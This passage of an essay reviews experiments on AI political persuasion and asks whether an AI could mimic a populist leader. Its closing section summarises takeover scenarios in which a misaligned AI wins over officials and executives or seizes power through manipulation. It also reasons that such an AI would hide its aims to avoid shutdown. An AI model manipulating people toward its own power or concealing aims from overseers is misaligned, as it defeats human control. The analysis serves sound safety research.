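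The closest test of an attack on the political system used the claim that American elections are rigged. In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) showed 4,955 Americans short messages written by GPT-4 or by professional political consultants. When arguing that elections are rigged, GPT-4's messages were 4.1 points more persuasive than the consultants' on a 100-point scale. The gap was 6.7 points when GPT-4 wrote in the style of the reader's own party. GPT-4 had no clear advantage when arguing that elections are not rigged.

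Belief in rigged elections can protect a leader who loses one, as it did Donald Trump after 2020. But the experiment measured only whether people believed the claim, and the claim leaves out the other half of the frame, a good and united people. No published experiment seems to have had an AI deliver the whole frame, and none of the studies described here had an AI argue for its own authority. Researchers could test the frame by having a chatbot defend the same policy in either populist or plain language, as Kollberg and colleagues did with their invented candidates. The success of facts and the weakness of moral appeals suggest that the populist version would not change more opinions, though appealing to a listener's moral values is not quite the same as using the frame.

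### When people know an AI is speaking

The contest with the debaters can't show how people react to an AI that identifies itself, because participants could only guess what they were talking to. When researchers have varied the label, it has made little difference. Chen and colleagues' chatbot introduced itself as a human to some people and as an AI to others, and it was equally persuasive either way.

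However, people dislike the idea of AI making political appeals. For *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain. Respondents read about a campaign that wanted to contact them, through either a human or a chatbot, either to inform or to persuade them on an issue they cared about.

In both countries, people found contact by chatbot less acceptable, less beneficial and more threatening to their freedom to make up their own minds. They also trusted the organisation behind it less and were more inclined to avoid campaigns in future. People also rated contact meant to persuade worse on these five measures, whoever made it. Using a chatbot did not consistently reduce people's willingness to take part in the conversation.

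These results are compatible with the finding that labels don't matter. Someone can disapprove of a campaign for using a chatbot and still find its argument about tuition fees convincing. A campaign that looked only at opinions on tuition fees would miss the harm to its reputation. Respondents judged a description, though, and might feel differently after a real conversation.

In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss a mistaken belief about economic policy with ChatGPT. It corrected the belief less effectively when people had reason to think it was politically biased. That gives politicians an incentive to call a chatbot partisan whenever it contradicts them.

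### People who can walk away

A political message has to reach voters before it can persuade them, but most experiments pay people to listen. Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants about £12 an hour and excluded those who failed an attention check. Participants talked with the AI or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes. Few voters would talk to a campaign's chatbot for that long without being paid.

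Suppose a chatbot wins over 13 of every 100 people who talk to it, and a campaign invites 10,000 voters to try it. The campaign gains 1,300 supporters if they all accept, but only 13 if one in a hundred does. An advertisement half as persuasive would gain 65 if a tenth of those voters watched it. The people who accept the chatbot invitation are also likely to be unusual, perhaps because they enjoy politics or already like the party.

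Chen and colleagues tried to include the cost of reaching people, and estimated that a campaign would pay $48 to $74 for each voter it persuaded with a chatbot, compared with $100 using ordinary methods. However, they thought ordinary methods could reach large numbers of people much more easily. They also made this estimate before chatbots overtook advertisements in their experiments, so a newer one might favour chatbots more.

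Some evidence suggests that people don't talk to chatbots only for the money. In the study of 19 models, participants could collect their fee after two exchanges but stayed for seven on average. Many voters also already ask chatbots about politics unprompted. A campaign can't easily exploit those conversations, but the company that runs the chatbot could, because it decides which positions its models will argue for.

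### From opinion to allegiance

Changing people's minds doesn't necessarily get them to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had chatbots encourage British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing required a name and email address. A conversation about the petition raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and by 19.7 in the second.

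Facts worked well on opinions but were the least effective way to get signatures, adding 16.2 points against 23.7 for a chatbot that could also use emotion, appeals to identity and small initial commitments. The versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that gained most signatures, although the researchers compared only 15 versions in one experiment and eight in the other, too few to rule out a modest connection. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, whereas the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. Kustov and Dai similarly found that populist candidates' use of the frame mainly encouraged people who already agreed with the candidate to vote. If an AI used the frame, we would expect it to help mainly by getting sympathisers to act.

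Allegiance requires more than an opinion or a signature. A chatbot that changes someone's mind about tuition fees still has to persuade them separately about the minimum wage. A loyal follower adopts a leader's positions without hearing an argument, as many Republicans did when Barber and Pope told them what Trump thought. Loyalty also has to survive disappointment, and a 15-minute survey is too short to test that.

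The first petition experiment offers slight evidence of something like loyalty to the organisation behind the petition, though not to the chatbot. At the end, participants could move a donation from that organisation to another charity. Those who had discussed the petition with the chatbot were 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave the money where it was. But they made this choice minutes after the conversation, and they gave up nothing by leaving the donation in place.

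The conspiracy experiments suggest more strongly that people defer to the chatbot itself. It moved participants towards a theory and then, in a second conversation that corrected the first, back again. Participants who trusted AI more moved further in both directions, while frequent users of AI moved less. But the chatbot began the second conversation by admitting that the first had misled them, then rebutted the earlier claims one by one, so participants may just have been following the better argument.

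Barber and Pope's method could separate the two explanations. Researchers would tell some regular users of a chatbot that it favours a policy and others that it opposes it, without giving reasons. If users moved towards whichever view they heard, as Trump's supporters did, that would be evidence of deference to the chatbot. Showing that this deference was loyalty would take longer, because researchers would have to see whether those users stayed with the chatbot after it had given them bad advice.

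## Which parts of the populist appeal could an AI reproduce?

Researchers have not yet tested whether a chatbot's users would follow it the way many Republicans followed Donald Trump. But several people have already asked the public to accept an AI as a politician.

In a 2024 article for The Loop, Silvija Vuković of the University of Zagreb uses the term "chatbot politicians" for AI systems developed specifically to run for office. In 2017 Nick Gerritsen of New Zealand created SAM, which he presented as a neutral representative of all New Zealanders. According to Vuković, the Russian technology company Yandex put forward its system Alisa as a potential candidate for president in 2018 and promised politics based on "clear algorithms". Michihito Matsuda campaigned that year for an AI mayor in Tama, a city in western Tokyo. The artists' collective Computer Lars designed Leader Lars, which leads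 Denmark's Synthetic Party.

In every case, people made the claim for the system. Matsuda, the candidate in Tama, wanted AI to replace human politicians. He had run for mayor in 2014 and lost by 31,828 votes to 3,509, according to SoraNews24's *Candidate running for mayor in one of Tokyo's districts wants AI* (2018). With the AI he won about 4,000 votes and came third, so the AI made little visible difference. In Britain's 2024 general election, the businessman Steve Endacott stood in Brighton as "AI Steve" and got 179 votes. Little-known candidates usually do badly, so these results are weak evidence against AI candidates in general.

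The table compares what human populists rely on with what an AI could offer.

| Part of the appeal | What a human leader relies on | Does an AI have it? | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accusing an elite | Listeners who think the speaker is on their side | It can argue the case well, but its owners may belong to the elite | Moderate for the argument, none for an AI that argues for its own authority |
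| Claiming to be incorruptible | A clean record or an outsider's reputation | Partly: software has no use for a bribe, but the people who control it may | Weak: mostly developers' promises |
| Claiming to know the general will | A claim to share the people's outlook | It can collect far more opinions, but they don't add up to one will | Strong for the mathematics, weak on whether voters mind |
| Speaking to each follower directly | Rallies and broadcasts | Yes, and it can answer everybody | Strong for changing opinions, very weak for loyalty |
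| Being one of the people | Shared speech, tastes and experience | No, though it may seem to understand them | Moderate, from experiments on human politicians |
| Taking personal risks | Prison, exile or defeat | No, though its backers can take them | Weak: a few careers and some reasoning |
| Breaking rules to prove sincerity | A reputation among the powerful to lose | Hardly: people can blame a fault or the company | Weak: small experiments on human speakers |
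| Standing as one name for many demands | A vague symbol and a familiar person | It can supply a name, but precise answers would spoil the vagueness | Very weak: theory only |

### Accusing the elite, with clean hands

Vuković argues that the case for chatbot politicians is itself populist, because its advocates say that AI serves the will of the people while human politicians are biased and selfish. This description fits some advocates better than others. She reports that one of them, Matsuda, called humans corrupt and "stupid". Voters are human too, so his complaint leaves no virtuous people to set against the elite and is closer to a general argument for replacing human judgment.

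An AI can write the accusation against the elite, since GPT-4 out-argued professional consultants on the claim that American elections are rigged. But this half of the frame seems to win few votes by itself. An AI might avoid one difficulty that human politicians face, since it isn't one of the politicians it accuses.

Matsuda made the simplest claim of incorruptibility. CNN Türk's *Bu robot belediye başkanlığına aday* quotes him promising a fair and balanced city government free of bribery, favouritism and emotion. In September 2025 the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella as a minister and similarly promised that it would keep corruption out of public contracts.

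An AI that replaced an official could partly keep the populist promise to end corruption, because software has no bank account and no relatives to hire. But the people who choose its training data, write its instructions and can replace it could still take bribes, and a company that wanted a contract would approach them instead.

A system can also be biased without corruption. Vuković mentions a study that found an early ChatGPT would most likely have voted Green in Germany and the Netherlands. She also recalls Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations and in 2016 picked up racist expressions from Twitter users in less than a day.

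Matsuda has since offered an answer to some of this. The Spectator Australia describes a version of his plan in which anybody could inspect the algorithms and revise them to correct errors and biases. That would make it harder to hide an instruction to favour one bidder. It would help less with bias from the training data, because even experts can't work out a large model's judgments from its code.

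### One will from many wishes

According to Vuković, Matsuda thinks elections will become unnecessary because AI will "automatically detect the political will of every single person in a country". Hugo Chávez claimed to know the people's will because he was one of them. Matsuda's claim sounds more scientific because the AI would ask everybody and calculate the answer.

Matsuda's AI would collect what each person wants and present it as what the people want collectively. Rousseau distinguished the two as the will of all and the general will.

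Suppose a town of 100 voters has money for only one of three things, and an AI knows exactly how each voter ranks them.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Reopen the emergency ward | Buy ambulances | Cut the local tax |
| 35 | Cut the local tax | Buy ambulances | Reopen the emergency ward |
| 25 | Buy ambulances | Cut the local tax | Reopen the emergency ward |

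If the option with the most first choices wins, the town reopens the ward. If the top two options go to a run-off, the 25 ambulance supporters switch to the tax cut, which wins 60 votes to 40. If the AI compares the options in pairs, ambulances win, beating the ward 60 to 40 and the tax cut 65 to 35. These three reasonable rules give different winners even though the AI has made no mistake about anybody's wishes, so somebody has to decide the result by choosing a rule.

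Comparing pairs doesn't always produce a winner either. If the voters had formed three equal groups that ranked the options in rotation, the ward could beat the ambulances, the ambulances beat the tax cut, and the tax cut beat the ward.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that better rules can't remove the difficulty. When people rank three or more options, no rule can always combine their rankings into one consistent ranking while meeting three modest conditions. First, if everybody prefers one option to another, the combined ranking must put that option higher. Second, the combined order of any two options must depend only on how people order those two. Third, no single person's ranking may always prevail.

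Arrow's proof covers rankings, so an AI could try to avoid its result by measuring how strongly people feel. Somebody would then have to choose a scale for comparing the strength of different people's wishes. People who knew that strong feelings counted for more would also have a reason to exaggerate.

Chatbots can shift people's opinions in one conversation, so an AI that interviewed the whole country could also help shape the popular will it reported.

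Matsuda's promises conflict on this point. He said the AI's policies would benefit the majority of Tama's residents, and also that 99 people in 100 would be satisfied, but a policy that suits 51 people in 100 can leave the other 49 unhappy.

The Japanese party Team Mirai uses similar technology but claims less for it. Schneier on Security's *Team Mirai and Democracy* (2026) describes an AI interviewer that takes voters through an issue, answers their questions and challenges their thinking. By 7 December it had held more than 8,200 interviews on about fifteen topics, according to the same site's *Rewiring Democracy Now*. The interviews averaged more than half an hour and took about five thousand hours in all, nearly a third of which went on a bill to reduce the size of Japan's parliament. Anyone can read the anonymous interviews and check whether the interviewer pushed people towards an answer.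 Elected humans then make the decisions and answer for them.

### Running the state like a firm

Populists say the people already know what is good for them, and technocrats say experts do. Matsuda promised both, since the data would come from the people and the solution from an AI with superior powers of calculation. Caramani (2017), in *Will vs. Reason*, explains why the two ideas are easier to combine than they seem.

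The political scientist Daniele Caramani compares populism and technocracy with government by parties. Parties offer rival ways of combining people's interests, and voters choose between them and can punish the winners at the next election. Populists and technocrats both reject this. They believe a society has a single common interest that somebody can discover, so they see rival interests as a distraction from it and parties as a distortion between the public and its rulers. They also leave little room for holding rulers to account. Populists treat the leader and the people as one, so punishing the leader would mean the people punishing themselves. Technocrats think the public can't judge experts' work.

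Populists look for the common interest in the people's will, while technocrats look for it through reason and scientific method. Caramani adds that in practice populist leaders often decide for themselves what the people's will is. Populist leaders and technocrats are therefore both trusted to rule, with wide freedom to interpret what the country needs.

The nearest human precedent for an AI claimant is the Czech billionaire Andrej Babiš. His party, ANO, won 18.65 per cent of the vote in October 2013 and became the second largest in parliament. Hanley and Vachudova (2018) attribute its success to a campaign that accused the established parties of incompetence and corruption and promised that Babiš would run the state efficiently, like a business. Buštíková and Guasti (2019), in *The state as a firm*, call this technocratic populism, which uses technical expertise to connect directly with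 the people, discredits opponents and discourages citizens from taking part in politics. Matsuda's future without elections would go further and end voting altogether.

In *Babiš's Government Is Not Good News for the Quality of Czech Democracy*, an interview for the European Center for Populism Studies, the political scientist Vlastimil Havlík says that ANO at first called itself neither left nor right and said the important thing was to get rid of the current politicians. He says that governing and the disputes over immigration later forced the party to take sides on many issues.

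An AI in office would have to take sides too. A firm's owners mostly agree that they want profit, so they can judge a manager by one number. But citizens disagree about how much they want hospitals, low taxes and clean rivers, and no manager can find the right balance by being efficient.

Babiš was prime minister from 2017 to 2021 and won again in 2025. In ECPS's *Babiš's Victory in Czechia Is a Big Win for Illiberalism in Europe*, the political scientist Lenka Buštíková called the 2025 result a big win for illiberalism. His career shows that voters will accept a claim to expertise alongside an attack on a corrupt elite, but it can't show that the claim would work without him. He is a familiar person with a fortune, and on Facebook he showed followers his untidy desk and presented himself as an exceptionally hard worker. He could both resemble his followers and serve as a symbol of them.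 In Caramani's scheme, populist leaders do both, while technocrats barely resemble their followers and don't serve as symbols of them at all.

### A private line to every follower

A chatbot can talk with everyone who wants to, whereas Chávez could take only a few calls on each Sunday broadcast. In *Communication and Populist Appeal of Chatbot Politicians*, Vuković argues that such a system persuades partly through the conversation itself. In her account, continuous exchange makes people feel heard, and the appearance of listening creates trust whatever the chatbot's policies are.

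The experiments on persuasion support only part of this. Conversations persuaded people more than written messages did, but sympathetic listening worked relatively badly. Trust may still grow over months of conversation, but the experiments were too short to measure that.

Private conversation also lacks the audience that Chávez's programme had. When he ordered a minister to mend a caller's roof, other people with leaking roofs saw him do it and could feel that he was on their side. If a chatbot helps a woman with her roof, other people don't see it. An organiser could publish such cases, but that would be broadcasting rather than private conversation.

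A chatbot can also tell each follower something different, such as promising a shopkeeper lower taxes and a nurse higher spending, but people can compare the answers. Either follower can save the conversation, and reporters and officials can pose as different voters and ask the same question many times. Regulators already test chatbots on a modest scale, as the Dutch data protection authority did with voting advice. Because the answers are in writing, a chatbot's makers would find it harder than a politician to claim that a reporter misheard.

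This objection has limits. Human politicians have always emphasized different issues to different audiences, such as farming to farmers and fees to students, and supporters who already trust the speaker may excuse a contradiction. Testing the AI also requires access, which a company could restrict. If the AI changed only its emphasis between audiences, testers would find nothing scandalous.

The better reason to doubt that tailoring matters is that it may achieve very little. The evidence on personalisation conflicts, but if the study of 19 models is right, a campaign whose chatbot promised each voter something different would risk a scandal for almost no gain. It would do better to give everybody the same argument.

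### How much does ordinariness matter?

An AI has never paid rent or waited for an ambulance, so it can't honestly claim to be one of the people. Whether that matters depends on how much voters want their politicians to be ordinary people.

*The Good Politician* (Valgarðsson, Jennings and colleagues, 2024) tested this in Argentina, Brazil, Croatia, France, Germany, India and Spain. In late 2021, 9,425 people saw pairs of invented politicians and chose which one they trusted more, making about 42,000 choices. Each profile combined randomly chosen descriptions of the politician's competence, honesty, manner and background. The table gives the advantage of each favourable description over its opposite.

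| Description of the politician | Advantage in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Handles duties well, rather than poorly | 12 |
| Means what they say, rather than saying what people want to hear | 9 |
| In touch with ordinary people, rather than out of touch | 7.6 |
| Careful about financial rules, rather than careless | 6.9 |
| Answers questions directly, rather than not always | 6.2 |
| Seeks others' views before deciding, rather than afterwards | 5.9 |
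| Very different from other politicians, rather than much like them | 3 |

An AI could plausibly claim several of these qualities. It answers questions, it can consult thousands of people before a decision, and it is different from other politicians, though that mattered least. People trusted former university professors more than former businesspeople, political advisers or trade unionists, which suggests that knowledge helps a politician win trust. If competence mattered most to everybody, an AI with a good record might do well without seeming ordinary.

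The people who most distrust politicians are also the most likely to want an alternative to them. Valgarðsson and colleagues placed respondents on a scale of trust in parliament, government and parties. The effect of being in touch was about six points smaller among the most trusting respondents than among the most distrustful, while the effect of competence was about eight points larger. On average, the effect of competence was about five points larger than that of being in touch. If average trust was about a third of the way up the scale, the two mattered about equally to the most distrustful. An AI that advertised its competence to these voters would therefore be emphasizing a quality they valued less than other voters did.

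Distrustful people valued meaning what one says even more than others did, with a difference of about 12 points across the scale. It is hard to know what this would involve for an AI. If it requires conviction, a chatbot that argues for whatever its instructions specify doesn't qualify. If it requires only that statements predict decisions, an AI might do better than most politicians, because testers could check its decisions against its statements thousands of times. But its owners could still change its instructions after the tests.

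The phrase "in touch" is also ambiguous. Respondents read that a politician seemed in touch "with everyday life and ordinary people like yourself", which Valgarðsson and colleagues acknowledge might suggest understanding or goodwill as well as being ordinary. An AI that had interviewed half the town might count as in touch if the phrase means understanding the town, but not if it requires having lived there. Researchers could separate the two meanings by describing some politicians as knowing how ordinary people live and others as living that way themselves. They could also include an AI among the profiles, since every politician in this experiment was a human without a party or policies.

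Human politicians don't have to be ordinary either. Valgarðsson and colleagues note that voters can see a privileged person as ordinary if the performance is good enough. Trump and Babiš, both billionaires, managed this. But voters must be able to imagine the politician as a neighbour, which is harder with an AI.

### Something to lose

Chávez went to prison for his failed coup, Perón spent almost eighteen years in exile, and Trump faced prosecution. Each could point to something he had lost or might lose. This makes a leader's promises more believable, because someone who only wanted a comfortable life would have stopped.

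An AI has no obvious way to show courage by taking personal risks. Its owners can switch it off, but nobody knows whether the system loses anything when they do, and they can start another copy. Its human backers can take risks for it, but they would then get the credit for courage.

Supporters might still feel that somebody had wronged their AI. OpenAI replaced its model GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, but restored the older model for paying customers within days because so many users who had grown fond of it complained. The episode doesn't show that these users would have accepted the model's political authority, but if a government banned a popular AI, the AI's users might feel wronged as well as inconvenienced.

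The appeal of breaking rules also depends on having something to lose. Hahl and colleagues argued that an obvious liar appeals to people partly because he gives up acceptance by the powerful. If a chatbot states an obvious falsehood, listeners can attribute it to a fault, its instructions or mischievous users, as with Microsoft's Tay, rather than to a brave decision.

A company can still market an AI as defiant. When Elon Musk's company xAI launched the chatbot Grok in 2023, it advertised a rebellious streak and a willingness to answer questions that other systems refused. Some people may like that, but the rebellion is plainly Musk's, and he is the one with a reputation to risk. Nobody has repeated the experiment by Hahl and colleagues with an AI as the liar.

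### A name that answers back

In Ernesto Laclau's theory, a movement's name works because each group can read its own demand into it. "AI" might work as such a name for a while, since a shopkeeper could take "let the AI decide" to mean fair taxes and a nurse could take it to mean more staff.

An AI would have trouble staying vague when its supporters asked about policy. A leader can answer a question about rents with "justice", but people use chatbots to get specific answers, and one that stayed vague would look broken. If it gave its real policy, a shopkeeper or a nurse who supported it might leave. If it promised each of them the policy they wanted, it would risk people discovering that its answers conflicted.

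Perón kept his coalition's attention from exile because there was only one of him, but an AI's owners replace it every few months, and rival companies sell similar AIs. The AI's name could outlast its versions, as a party's name outlasts its leaders, but the users who objected to losing GPT-4o were attached to that particular model and weren't satisfied by its successor. All this is inference from Laclau's theory.

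### The company behind the candidate

An AI that attacked the elite would probably belong to one of the richest companies in the world. Populists, especially on the left, already count executives among the elite, so an opponent could easily attack the AI by pointing out who owned it. Polls suggest that this would weaken its appeal, since people trust AI companies much less than they trust chatbots, and a chatbot that seems biased is less persuasive.

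Wealth doesn't automatically make someone part of the corrupt elite. The populist division is moral, so Babiš could attack a corrupt elite while being a billionaire himself. Followers who liked an AI could make the same kind of exception for its owner.

The objection also applies only to AI systems that big companies own. Computer Lars is an artists' collective. A campaign could also train a small open model to persuade about as well as a leading commercial one. A movement with its own system could truthfully say that no technology company controlled the system, though voters would have to trust whoever ran the movement.

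Péter Magyar's accusations against Viktor Orbán's circle were believable partly because he had belonged to it. A chatbot that accused its own maker might seem to have similar inside knowledge, though some listeners would suspect a publicity stunt or a malfunction. Nobody has tested which reaction would be more common.

### Would a misaligned AI campaign in the open?

People who worry about misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers didn't intend, have written about mass persuasion for years. In *Persuasion Tools*, Kokotajlo (2020) imagined programs that would analyse an audience, choose what it reads, talk to it or coach a human speaker. He expected these programs to improve gradually, and defences against them to improve too. He thought this would moderately reduce people's ability to reason together, but he didn't rule out a worse outcome.

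In Kokotajlo's account, people use AI tools, often on themselves, to become firmer believers in an ideology they already hold, and the AI does not seek votes itself. He expected a world with fewer and stronger ideologies, and gave a 5 per cent chance that this problem mattered more than the usual work on AI alignment. In the discussion under the post, he also sketched a case where an AI had aims of its own and persuaded people to carry them out. This would look like one group of humans conquering the others, since the soldiers, engineers and managers would all be human.

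In newer scenarios, the AI or the people controlling it also tend to win over a few powerful individuals before the public. In one ending of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo et al., 2025), a misaligned AI gains influence over company executives and government officials by giving them useful advice. The forum post *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* names the heads of AI companies as the first and most obvious targets, because they already expect AI to turn out well and are fond of what they have built. That is guesswork about particular people's characters, but an AI that needed to persuade only a few people wouldn't need mass appeal.

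Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* is about humans who use AI to seize power. A small group with exclusive access to advanced systems could use them to plan political strategy, write propaganda and find weaknesses in a constitution's safeguards. One member could serve as the leader and supply the personal history an AI lacks, such as a childhood in the right town or time in prison. Judging by the evidence about human leaders, this seems more likely to win a mass following than an AI campaigning under its own name.

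TakeOverBench's *AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation* describes a scenario in which an AI takes power through communication, social engineering and long-term planning. TakeOverBench presents this as one of many possible routes to takeover, which would become possible only once AI systems had certain dangerous capabilities.

These scenarios are arguments about what could happen, and they may feature quiet influence partly because it makes a plausible story. An AI would also have a practical reason not to ask openly to rule, since doing so would reveal its aims while people could still switch it off and would lead them to ask who owned it. A prolonged public campaign makes more sense for an AI that people already like and rely on.

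Nobody seems to have documented an AI that set out on its own initiative to win public support for its own authority. People ran the campaigns for SAM, Alisa, Leader Lars and the AI mayor of Tama, and researchers told the persuasive chatbots what to argue. The lack of documented cases is fairly good evidence that no AI has yet campaigned openly on any scale, because an open campaign has to be visible to work. It is much weaker evidence that no AI has sought support privately, where each listener sees only one conversation, or through a human candidate.
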